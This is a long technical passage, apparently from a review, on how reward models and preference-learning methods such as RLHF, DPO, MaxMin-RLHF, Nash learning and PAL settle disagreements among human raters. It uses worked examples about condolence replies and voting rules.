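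The group that supplied the ratings had a small effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, or from white rather than Black participants, scored nearly 0.05 higher on emotional awareness. The emotional awareness scores came from GPT-4o-mini, whose standard may be closer to that of the white participants, so the gap does not show that Black participants taught the models to be less caring. To check, the researchers would have had to show the finished models to people from each group.

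Toxicity also fell more with finer rating scales. Compared with the original models, it fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. But the researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the five-point one, and they left neutral answers out of the two-point scale, so its smaller reduction may be partly due to having less data.

They also compared two algorithms for training a model to be less toxic and more emotionally aware at the same time. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084. GRPO, which compares several of a model's own answers to one prompt, reduced toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. DPO reduced toxicity more, by 0.243, when that was its only target.

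The experiment that bears most directly on settling conflicts used five rules on the same toxicity ratings:

| Rule | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal, and that preserving it reduces toxicity 53% more than majority vote does. But the datasets they compared can't have been the same size. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating gives about three times as many as any rule that assigns one label to each response. Requiring full consensus would leave only about 250 responses, judging by the overall rate of disagreement. The researchers acknowledge that this rule produces fewer examples but do not report the size of each dataset. The poor result for full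 consensus may be due mainly to a shortage of data.

Size can't explain everything, because averaging did much better than majority vote even though both assign one label to each response. When only two or three people use a five-point scale, they often all give different answers, and the researchers in this study broke such ties at random. A "majority" label was therefore often one person's opinion, which would explain why majority vote did little better than picking a rater at random. It might have done considerably better with 50 raters for each response.

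Averaging the ratings also worked well, and the researchers found no clear difference between it and keeping every rating. Yet an average blends the minority's opinion with everyone else's, and nobody could tell from a score of 2.6 that two raters were offended. The experiment is therefore good evidence against throwing ratings away, but much weaker evidence that a model benefits from seeing the disagreement itself.

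Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minorities. GPT-4o-mini's scores agreed with two human experts' scores about 85% of the time on 50 responses, so the fall in toxicity is probably real. But a model can become less toxic by becoming bland. On some responses, the minority may have been the raters who saw nothing wrong, in which case a less toxic model would have moved away from their view. To test representation, the researchers would need to ask the outvoted raters whether they prefer the models trained with their ratings.

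### When one person's judgments conflict

A single rater can also have conflicting opinions about one output, and these may have to be settled in the training data. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of images of public spaces that they built over two years with 30 community organisations in Montreal. Participants came up with 634 ideas about what makes a place inclusive, and the group reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

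Eighteen people then compared pairs of images made by the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. For each pair, the software picked three of the six criteria at random, because participants in a trial had found using all six too tiring. For each criterion, participants moved a slider towards the image they preferred or left it in the middle. The full dataset contains 37,710 comparisons.

The researchers used 35,510 of these to fine-tune the generator with DPO, which needs one preferred image in each pair. When a participant preferred different images on different criteria, the researchers took a majority vote among the criteria. Suppose the left image shows a leafy square with benches and steps, and the right image shows a plain, level square. A wheelchair user slightly prefers the left for comfort and invitingness (0.2 out of 1 each) but strongly prefers the right for accessibility (1 out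 of 1). The left image wins by two criteria to one, and the generator learns to favour a square that she can't enter. If the researchers had averaged the slider positions, the right image would have won.

The criteria are also selected at random, and each one comes up for only half of the pairs on average. If accessibility hadn't come up for this pair, the data wouldn't include her objection to the steps.

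Participants preferred the fine-tuned generator's images to the original's 700 times, preferred the original's 300 times, and gave a neutral answer about 1,100 times. (The paper gives the total as 2,200, but the three figures add up to the 2,100 that Mushkani reports in his thesis.) The images improved most on criteria with more training data, such as comfort and invitingness. The new images had clearer paths and more seating but did not reliably include ramps, tactile paving or multilingual signs. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that the vote among criteria may have hidden which qualities people cared about.

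They also left neutral answers out of the training, although these were especially common for inclusivity and diversity. A participant who leaves the slider in the middle may like both squares, dislike both, or be unable to tell from a picture whether she would be welcome there, and the published dataset doesn't record which. It does keep the criteria separate, so another developer could train a generator on accessibility alone.

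## What does a single reward model do with disagreement?

A standard reward model gives each response only one score, even when the developer keeps every rater's judgment. If raters disagree about how to rank responses to the grieving user, one set of scores can't match all their rankings. Fitting the scores therefore settles the disagreement, and under simplifying assumptions it does so in the same way as a voting rule from the 18th century.

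### From comparisons to a voting rule

InstructGPT's reward model and Arena's leaderboard both use the Bradley–Terry model. If two responses to the same prompt have scores r(y) and r(z), the predicted share of raters who prefer y is

e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(z))) = σ(r(y) − r(z))

Each response has a strength equal to e raised to its score. Its predicted share of the votes is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so a response twice as strong as the other should win two-thirds of the time.

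Training compares these predictions with real choices. If a share p of raters prefer y to z, the average loss on that pair is

−p log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − (1 − p) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

This is InstructGPT's loss averaged over the raters on both sides. With two responses, the loss is smallest when the predicted share equals p. With three or more, each response's score affects the predictions for several pairs, and often no set of scores matches the raters' shares for every pair.

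Training adjusts the scores until no small change reduces the total loss. If every pair of responses comes up equally often, raising one response's score slightly changes the loss in proportion to the sum, over all its rivals, of its predicted share of wins minus its actual share. At the best fit this sum is zero, so each response's predicted and actual average win rates are equal. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the responses by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative.

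That average is the Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applied the result to RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that DPO gives the same result as RLHF in the same idealised setting.

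In a hypothetical case, the grieving user could get a secular reply, a religious one, or a mixed one such as "Lean on whatever gives you strength, whether that's faith, friends or time". Of the people asked, 55% prefer the secular reply, then the mixed one, then the religious one. The other 45% prefer the mixed reply, then the religious one, then the secular one.

| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted by the best fit |
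|---|---|---|
| Secular over mixed | 55% | 37% |
| Secular over religious | 55% | 73% |
| Mixed over religious | 100% | 82% |

The Borda scores are 0.55 for the secular reply, 0.725 for the mixed one and 0.225 for the religious one, so the mixed reply wins. The reward model gets each reply's average right, but it gets all three shares wrong and favors the wrong reply in the first row. These errors would remain even with unlimited data.

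Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which looks like data cleaning but changes the winner from the mixed reply to the secular one. The secular reply wins both of its contests, the mixed reply wins one and the religious reply wins none. The reward model is then trained on three unanimous results and ranks the replies by the number of contests they won, which is called Copeland's rule. With unanimous results, the best-fitting scores would be infinitely far apart, but a small penalty on large scores keeps them finite without changing the order.

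*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a finding by Xiao and colleagues, more favorable to current practice, that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison. But when a pair has only one label, the majority may be just the person who labeled it.

The Borda result is an idealisation that assumes the training data reflect the true split of opinion on every pair and the model can give each response any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that fitted scores closely followed Borda scores in a small artificial experiment. Real training data usually include a given pair only once, and reward models have to generalise to responses that nobody has compared. The theorem therefore describes the tendency of the loss function better than the behaviour of any particular chatbot.

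### The case for and against compromise

In the example, everybody ranks the mixed reply first or second, whereas 45% of people rank the secular reply last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones. That seems sensible for a chatbot that doesn't know whether the user is religious. A simple majority rule would instead give everyone the secular reply.

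The usual criticism is that Borda favours blandness. A mixed reply may comfort each group less than a reply written for that group, and a distinctive reply that some people love and others dislike will tend to lose to one that nobody minds. Borda also overrides a majority, since 55% of people would choose the secular reply over the mixed one. It can find a compromise only if the candidate replies include one. If raters see only the secular and religious replies, Borda gives the same result as a majority vote.

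Borda also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% claimed to prefer the religious reply to the mixed one, the mixed reply's score would fall to 0.45 and the religious reply's would rise to 0.50, so the secular reply would win with 0.55. Paid contractors have little to gain from this, but an organised group of users might try it on a public voting site.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied the effect of training one reward model on judgments made by two different standards. They used Anthropic's public comparisons, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained reward models on each group's choices separately and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a chatbot to break its rules.

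| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the skill at judging helpfulness but preferred the harmful reply nearly seven times as often as the model trained only on harmlessness. The conflict here came from two sets of instructions rather than two cultures, but in both cases the reward model has no information about which standard a rater was using. A compromise that works for a condolence message may work poorly for a request that one set of raters considers dangerous.

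### How near-copies change the winner

A Borda score measures how popular a response is relative to the others in the pool, so it depends on which responses the pool contains. Suppose the two rankings stay the same but the split is now 70–30. The secular reply leads the mixed one by 0.70 to 0.65. A developer then adds a second religious reply that differs from the first by one synonym.

Seventy per cent of people prefer the secular reply to the new one, so its score stays at 0.70. Everyone prefers the mixed reply to the new one, so its score rises to (0.30 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77. The mixed reply now ranks first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

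Copies can help the secular reply too. In the original 55–45 case, the mixed reply wins comfortably, but if the pool contains nine near-identical secular replies instead of one, and people are indifferent among them, each secular reply scores 0.51, just above the mixed reply's 0.505. This matters in practice because models repeat themselves, as GPT-4o did when Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled it in the ordinary way.

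*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies of responses. In a small demonstration, GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and also played the raters, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original descriptions gave the highest average score to those about romance. When the researchers added near-copies and trained again, descriptions about art scored highest.

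Their remedy weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The two religious replies would then share roughly the weight that one had before, and the secular reply would keep its lead. In the Paris demonstration, average scores barely changed when the researchers added copies.

Someone still has to define "closer", and Procaccia and colleagues used distances between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces to represent a text. An embedding might place "May God comfort you" and "May Allah comfort you" very close together, although many mourners would not think them interchangeable. The researchers don't claim to know how common the problem is. They point out that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide neatly by topic, and they tested only one prompt with simulated raters.

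### How strongly people care

Comparisons record which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 60% of users prefer a secular reply to a religious one by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, while 40% prefer the religious reply by 0.9. If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, the secular reply wins 60–40. But the religious reply has the higher average benefit, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30.

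Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the developer trains the chatbot on customers' comparisons of its responses, it mentions the grants less. Most users save a little time, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

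A better algorithm for fitting the comparisons doesn't solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method can always rank responses correctly by average benefit, because populations with different averages can produce identical data. Borda gets the ranking right when individual opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response. That is unlikely for these replies, since a prayer probably divides people more than advice to call a friend does.

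Maximising average benefit may not always be the right goal, because it can favour the people with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to these people could be dangerous. A small group that intensely wanted a chatbot to insult a rival faith could outweigh a large majority that was mildly against it.

In practice, comparisons contain some information about how strongly people prefer a reply, because people choose inconsistently. The stronger someone's preference, the less often they pick the other reply. Gölz and colleagues model this by assuming that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model. A person who values one reply more than another by d chooses it with probability σ(η × d), where a higher η means more consistent choices.

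In the 60–40 example, this inconsistency makes the religious reply win the comparisons when η is below about 16. Above that, people with a slight preference act on it more than 83% of the time, and the secular reply wins. People's choices therefore give less information about how much they care as they choose more reliably.

### The worst case

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage by a method's **distortion**, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average benefit. They assume that each person's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1.

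If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

Borda's distortion is never more than D². The table shows what these formulas give for three levels of consistency.

| η | Chance of choosing a reply that is better by 0.1 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
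|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 20 | 88% | 10 | 100 |

Borda's distortion may be lower than its upper bound, but Gölz and colleagues show that it is always above the lowest possible distortion, and at least about η when η is large. Nash learning instead trains on the comparisons without reducing them to one score, and it achieves the lowest possible distortion.

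To see why some loss is unavoidable, suppose that η = 5 and that about 2.5% of people get the full benefit of 1 from one particular reply and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that reply and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group almost always chooses its preferred reply, while everyone else chooses against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison splits 50–50. The data look as if nobody cares which reply they get, even though that one reply gives people about 2.5 times as much benefit, on average, as any other.

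The same example shows why the ratios can mislead. The average benefits are about 0.025 and 0.01, so all the replies are nearly worthless to most people and the absolute loss is tiny. Distortion describes the worst case across possible populations and doesn't predict the loss in a typical one.

RLHF does worse when the language model has to stay close to its starting point, as it normally does. Distortion can then grow exponentially with η. In Gölz and colleagues' example, raters mostly compare each of two replies with a popular third one that the language model almost never writes. The scores are accurate enough for those comparisons but can put the first two replies in the wrong order, and the language model can realistically produce only those two.

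This example depends on raters seeing a very different mix of responses from the mix the model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can also occur when the compared responses come from the starting model itself, as most of InstructGPT's did.

### When everyone agrees and still loses

If a reward model could score each response independently, a response that everyone prefers to another would always rank above it. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so adjusting the score of one response also changes the scores of others that share its features.

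Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that this can reverse a unanimous preference. They studied reward models that describe each response as a list of numbers and score it by a weighted sum of those numbers. The example below has the same structure as their proof, but its labels and numbers are illustrative. Sixty per cent of people like detail and value warmth four times as much as detail. The other 40 per cent want less detail and don't care about warmth.

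| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1 | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers reply 5 to reply 6. The larger group prefers it because it is slightly warmer, and the smaller group because it is slightly less detailed. But the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model weights detail at about 0.22 and warmth at about 0.09, so it scores reply 5 lower than reply 6.

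This happens because the four warm replies are also the four detailed ones. Detail alone can account for most of the votes, so giving warmth more weight does little to improve the fit. To rank reply 5 above reply 6, the model would have to give warmth more than twice the weight of detail, which would worsen the fit to the many comparisons among the other replies.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. The proof shows that such cases exist for Bradley–Terry and a wide family of similar methods, but not how often they occur. Most large reward models also learn their features during training rather than using a fixed list. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later found the same failure in richer kinds of reward model. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a different way to fit the weights, which overrules unanimous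 and majority preferences less often than the usual one.

More detailed features don't necessarily make a single score fit better, because they can reveal disagreements that no score can represent. Suppose three equal groups rank the replies to the grieving user as follows:

- secular, mixed, religious
- mixed, religious, secular
- religious, secular, mixed

Two-thirds of people prefer the secular reply to the mixed one, two-thirds prefer the mixed reply to the religious one, and two-thirds prefer the religious reply to the secular one. To fit these majorities, a reward model would have to score secular about 0.69 above mixed, mixed about 0.69 above religious, and religious about 0.69 above secular, which is impossible. The best it can do is give all three replies the same score and predict that people are evenly split on every pair.

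A coarser reward model that couldn't distinguish the mixed reply from the religious one would not detect this cycle, but the disagreement would remain. Dong and colleagues prove that one part of a reward model's error comes from features too coarse to distinguish responses, and the other from preferences that no single score can fit. Adding features reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. In experiments on artificial data and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

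### From a small gap to a single answer

As in the sycophancy example, reinforcement learning can magnify a small gap between scores. In the idealised version, training multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(k × score), where k is the strength of the optimisation, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Return to the case where 55% of people rank the secular reply first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.53 for the mixed reply, 0 for the secular one and −0.99 for the religious one. If the language model starts out equally likely to give each, these are its probabilities after training:

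| k | Mixed | Secular | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 33% | 12% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |

A majority would choose the secular reply over the mixed one, but a strongly optimised model hardly ever gives the secular reply. Strong optimisation can also make a model heavily favour one reply when raters are almost evenly divided. If only two replies are available and raters split 51–49, the gap between the scores is 0.04. With k at 50, a model that initially gave each reply half the time would give the slightly more popular one 88% of the time.

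This narrowing is called **preference collapse**. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats it as the extreme form of a bias that comes from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The bias exists even when optimisation is mild. Suppose raters split 60–40 in favour of a secular reply over a religious one, and k is 1. A model that began at 50–50 would end at 60–40 and match the raters. A model that began at 90–10 would end at 93–7, further from the raters than when it started.

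For one grieving user, a model that always gives the most widely acceptable reply may well be better than one that picks a reply at random. More is lost when variety is useful in itself, as in requests for stories or baby names. Collapse also affects the next round of feedback if the trained model writes the candidate responses, because the 45% of people who prefer the religious reply to the secular one would almost never see it.

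## Which training methods keep different groups' preferences apart?

A single reward model reduces raters' conflicting preferences to one score per response before the language model learns from them. Several newer methods preserve more of the disagreement during training. These methods serve different purposes, so a developer first has to decide what the finished model should do when people disagree.

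### What the model should do with disagreement

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) precisely defines the three aims that the grieving user's case illustrated earlier.

An **Overton pluralistic** model gives every reasonable answer, either as a list or in one combined reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Developers could find these answers by surveying people, grouping similar responses and dropping those with too little support. A cut-off that is too low would present fringe claims as equal to well-supported ones, while one that is too high would exclude minority views, much as a majority vote does.

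The developer of a **steerable** model, which follows a stated perspective, has to decide which perspectives to allow. A broad perspective such as "Brazilian" can lead to stereotyped answers.

A **distributional** model gives each opinion in proportion to how many people in a population hold it. A general chatbot that did this would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a product like ChatGPT should match.

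Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by these aims and by whose preferences served as the reference, counting some papers more than once. The distributional aim had 18 entries, the steerable aim had 16 and Overton pluralism had only four. None of those four covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the suggestion that ordinary training may already keep different groups' preferences apart to some extent, because long replies tend to include several perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model specifically to offer several perspectives.

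### A reward model for each group

If one score can't represent two groups, a developer can train a reward model for each. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this without group labels, but the developer must link each comparison to its rater and choose how many groups to look for. The expectation-maximisation algorithm starts with a rough reward model for each group, matches each rater to the model that best fits their choices, refits each model to its raters' comparisons, and repeats.

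The next step trains one language model on all the reward models at once. Training looks for the policy (the language model's overall pattern of replies) that makes this quantity as large as possible:

the lowest average reward that any group receives − the penalty for drifting

Improving the replies for a group that is already well served does nothing for this objective. Only the worst-off group counts.

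Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a minimum for how badly ordinary RLHF must serve a group. This minimum rises when the group's preferences are more distinctive and when other people supply a larger share of the comparisons. If two groups supply 80% and 20% of the comparisons, the minimum is four times as high for the smaller group. It also depends on technical constants that a developer would struggle to estimate, so the theorem shows that some loss is unavoidable but doesn't show that the loss is large.

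To demonstrate the problem, Chakraborty and colleagues built two artificial groups from a collection of film reviews. The majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. After ordinary RLHF, the language model wrote very positive text but did not keep it short. They report that their method did better, both with the small GPT-2 and with the larger Tulu2-7B.

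The film-review groups are easy to reconcile because a review can be both short and positive, but a condolence message can't both mention God and leave God out. When groups want incompatible things, no training method can satisfy them all with one reply, so the developer has to choose how to trade one group's satisfaction against another's.

### One choice under three rules

Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another, and a developer can choose among three policies. The satisfaction scores are hypothetical and run from 0 to 1.

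| Policy | Larger group | Smaller group | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.20 | **0.76** | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Y | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | **0.68** | 0.60 |
| Z | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.62** |

The weighted mean is 0.8 × the larger group's score + 0.2 × the smaller group's score. It selects X because the larger group's modest gain outweighs the smaller group's severe loss.

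The weighted geometric mean raises the larger group's score to the power 0.8, raises the smaller group's to the power 0.2, and multiplies the results. Very low scores from either group lower the result, and a score of zero from either makes it zero. This method narrowly selects Y. Economists call this kind of rule Nash welfare. The survey by Halpern and colleagues illustrates it with one reply worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but Nash welfare favours the first.

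The worst-off rule, which MaxMin-RLHF uses, selects Z. Moving from Y to Z makes four-fifths of users lose 0.08 each so that the other fifth can gain 0.02. Even someone who cares a great deal about minorities might think that gain too small to justify the loss.

All three results depend on decisions that the rules don't settle, such as how much weight each group gets. The mean switches from X to Y once the smaller group's weight passes one-third. If a developer weights the two groups equally, Y wins by 0.65 to 0.55. But if someone then divides the larger group into three age bands with identical preferences, there are four equally weighted groups, and X wins by 0.725 to 0.675. Wu and Bodhwani warn that splitting a perspective in this way increases its influence even though nobody's preferences have changed.

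The result also depends on how the groups are defined. The 20% might consist of two communities of equal size, one of which rates Z at 0.94 and the other at 0.30, while both rate Y at 0.60. The worst-off rule would then select Y. A developer who treated the two communities as one group would see an average rating of 0.62 for Z, choose it, and wrongly believe that it protected everyone in the 20%.

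The scores must also mean the same thing for both groups. Suppose the smaller group rates every policy 0.1 higher out of politeness. The worst-off rule now selects Y instead of Z, and the geometric mean selects X instead of Y. The mean still selects X, because every policy's mean score rises by the same amount.

Reward models make this problem worse, because raters' comparisons don't determine where a model's zero point lies. A developer can add any constant to one group's rewards without changing how well the model fits that group's comparisons, but the constant can change which group looks worst off. MaxMin-RLHF therefore needs a convention for setting the zero points.

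Each rater also has to make more than one comparison. If every rater makes only one and the result is 50–50, the population may be indifferent, or it may consist of two groups with strong, opposite preferences. The geometric mean would treat those cases differently, but the data are identical. According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell such populations apart under fairly mild assumptions.

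### Predicting a range of scores

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in the paper that connected RLHF with Borda, needs neither groups nor rater identities. Despite its name, it doesn't try to match a population's proportions. It takes ordinary comparisons and trains a reward model to predict a range of possible scores for each response instead of one. In one version, response y has an average score μ(y) and a spread σ(y), and the predicted share of raters who prefer y to z is

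Φ((μ(y) − μ(z)) / √(σ(y)² + σ(z)²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability.

Suppose a prayer and a neutral message both have an average score of 0, but the prayer's spread is 2 and the neutral message's is 0.5. They would split the votes evenly against each other. The neutral message would beat a clumsy reply with an average of −1 and a spread of 0.5 92% of the time, while the prayer would beat it only 69% of the time. Against a better reply with an average of 1 and the same spread of 0.5, the neutral message would win 8% of the time and the prayer 31%. The prayer's results are closer to 50% in both cases, so the reward model can learn that opinion on it varies more.

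A cautious developer could then judge each response by a low score within its range, such as the tenth percentile, where the neutral message scores −0.64 and the prayer −2.56. Siththaranjan and colleagues report that this kind of scoring made their reward model less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Their comparisons came from real people, but the raters were grouped by the instructions they received rather than by culture.

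Caution is a drawback in cultural disagreements because it steers the model away from anything that divides people, including the reply a devout user would value most. The range also doesn't show who disagrees, and careless raters could produce the same near-even results as sincere opponents. The method is better for flagging contentious responses than for serving both sides.

### Training without scores

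Nash learning from human feedback drops the score. Instead, a developer trains a model to predict the share of people who would prefer one reply to another, then treats training as a game between two language models. Each writes a reply and is trained to increase the predicted share of people who prefer its reply to the other's. The goal is a model whose worst result against any rival is as good as possible. In practice, the language model trains against versions of itself.

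When the list of replies is fixed and there is no penalty for drifting, the solution is a voting rule called a **maximal lottery**. It assigns probabilities to the replies so that no other reply or mixture of replies would beat it on average.

The difference from a reward model appears when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40% of people rank the replies to the grieving user as secular, mixed, religious. Another 35% rank them as mixed, religious, secular, and 25% as religious, secular, mixed. The secular reply beats the mixed one by 30 percentage points, the mixed reply beats the religious one by 50, and the religious reply beats the secular one by 20. The maximal lottery gives the secular reply 50% of the time, the religious one 30% and the mixed one 20%. With these probabilities, the lottery's expected margin against each reply is zero.

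These probabilities differ from the shares of people who rank each reply first, which are 40%, 25% and 35%, so a maximal lottery doesn't achieve the distributional aim. It also randomizes only when no reply beats all the others. In the earlier case, 55% of people ranked the secular reply first and 45% ranked it last. A majority preferred it to each alternative, so the lottery would always choose it, whereas Borda chose the mixed reply.

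Nash learning guarantees the lowest possible distortion in average benefit, about η/2 when η, the consistency of people's choices, is large. The guarantee still holds when training penalizes drift from the starting model, provided that the comparison is with policies that drift no further. Near-copies of a reply can still change the result, although exact copies cannot.

The guarantee is a theorem about assumed preferences rather than a result from raters in any culture. It covers only average benefit, so it does not guarantee a minority any minimum benefit.

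### A small set of calibrated reward models

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) keeps several reward models without trying to identify which group each rater belongs to. The method needs several raters for each pair of responses and uses only how they split, which the reward models should match. If 60% of raters prefer the secular reply, reward models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. Training tries to minimise the average squared difference between these two shares, and a set of models for which this average is small is **pairwise calibrated**.

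The reward models are trained one at a time. If the first scores the secular reply higher, it represents the population as unanimous and overstates support for that reply by 40 percentage points. The second is trained on that error, so it scores the religious reply higher. The algorithm then adjusts the models' weights, here to 0.6 and 0.4, and a third reward model is trained on any errors that remain on other prompts.

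A small set of reward models can approximate the preferences of a large population, just as a small poll can. If a developer could copy the tastes of 25 randomly chosen people, the typical error would be at most 10 percentage points, however large the population. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the number of raters. They also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable even for one prompt, so their training method only approximates one.

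They tested it on four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and a set of Reddit post summaries, all judged by human raters, and PersonalLLM, which was scored by models. On all four, two to four reward models matched the raters' splits better than the best possible single reward model, and the gains tapered off at about six models.

That comparison favours the new method, because it reduces a single reward model's output to one vote on each pair. On a 60–40 pair, such a vote has a squared error of at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry reward model can predict a probability instead, and could predict 60% for that pair with no error. Halpern and colleagues' choice is easier to defend as a description of the finished chatbot, since a strongly optimised chatbot gives nearly the same reply every time, even when the scores differ only slightly.

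A developer can use the set of reward models for any of the three aims by training a separate language model on each one. The system can then show replies from all the language models, choose the one that best fits a user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights.

Choosing one model to fit a user is the riskiest of these, because the reward models don't correspond to real groups. Suppose 60% of people prefer the secular reply to the grieving user, and 60% prefer a short answer to a question about recipes. Anywhere from 20% to 60% of people might prefer both, and the same set of reward models would be calibrated in every case. A user who chose the language model that offers prayers might also get long recipes, only because the algorithm happened to combine those tastes.

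Halpern and colleagues also show that a developer can remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This might remove the tastes of a malicious rater or those of a small community that disagrees with nearly everyone else, and a developer can't tell which from the splits alone. Halpern and colleagues didn't test whether the method represented different cultures.

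### Placing each person among shared tastes

To tailor a model to a particular person, a developer has to know which comparisons that person made. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) uses the ideal point model from psychology, which treats each response as a point in space. Each person also has an ideal point and tends to prefer the response closer to it.

Few people make enough comparisons for a program to locate their ideal points from scratch. PAL therefore learns a small number of shared prototypes, p₁ to p_K, and describes person i as a blend of them:

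ideal point of person i = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Each person has her own weights w, which add up to 1. Suppose a fully secular prototype is at 0 on a line, a fully religious one is at 1, and the mixed reply is at 0.5. Someone with weights of 0.8 on the secular prototype and 0.2 on the religious one has an ideal point of 0.2, so she prefers the secular reply, then the mixed one. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an ideal point of 0.7 and slightly prefers the mixed reply to the religious one. For a new user, the developer keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only her weights from a few comparisons.

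PAL works very well on simulated groups. In one test, Chen and colleagues added colour filters to generated images and gave two sets of simulated users opposite tastes in colour. PAL predicted 95.2% of choices correctly, against 75.4% for a reward model that used one set of preferences for everyone. In another test, each simulated user had an interest such as art or mathematics, and PAL's accuracy approached 100% once it had as many prototypes as there were interests.

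With real raters, the advantage almost vanished. On comparisons of Reddit summaries, PAL was right 59.3% of the time with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how OpenAI collected the data. It had given the raters strict criteria and kept the ones who agreed with its researchers, which left few differences to learn. They found similarly little disagreement in Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of choices between generated images. When different users had judged the same pair in its training set, they agreed 94% of the time.

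Their explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a method for learning diverse preferences can't make up for a hiring process that removes that diversity. But 59% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. PAL may have missed real differences because its description of the summaries was too crude, or because the raters differed in ways that a blend of a few prototypes can't capture. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities, and it didn't compare raters by culture.

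Other personalised methods work similarly. They represent each user by a short list of numbers or by weights on shared reward models, estimate these from a few of that user's choices, and use them to adjust a common model. All of them need enough data from each person. Chen and colleagues found in simulations that fitting diverse preferences with too few comparisons per user made predictions worse.

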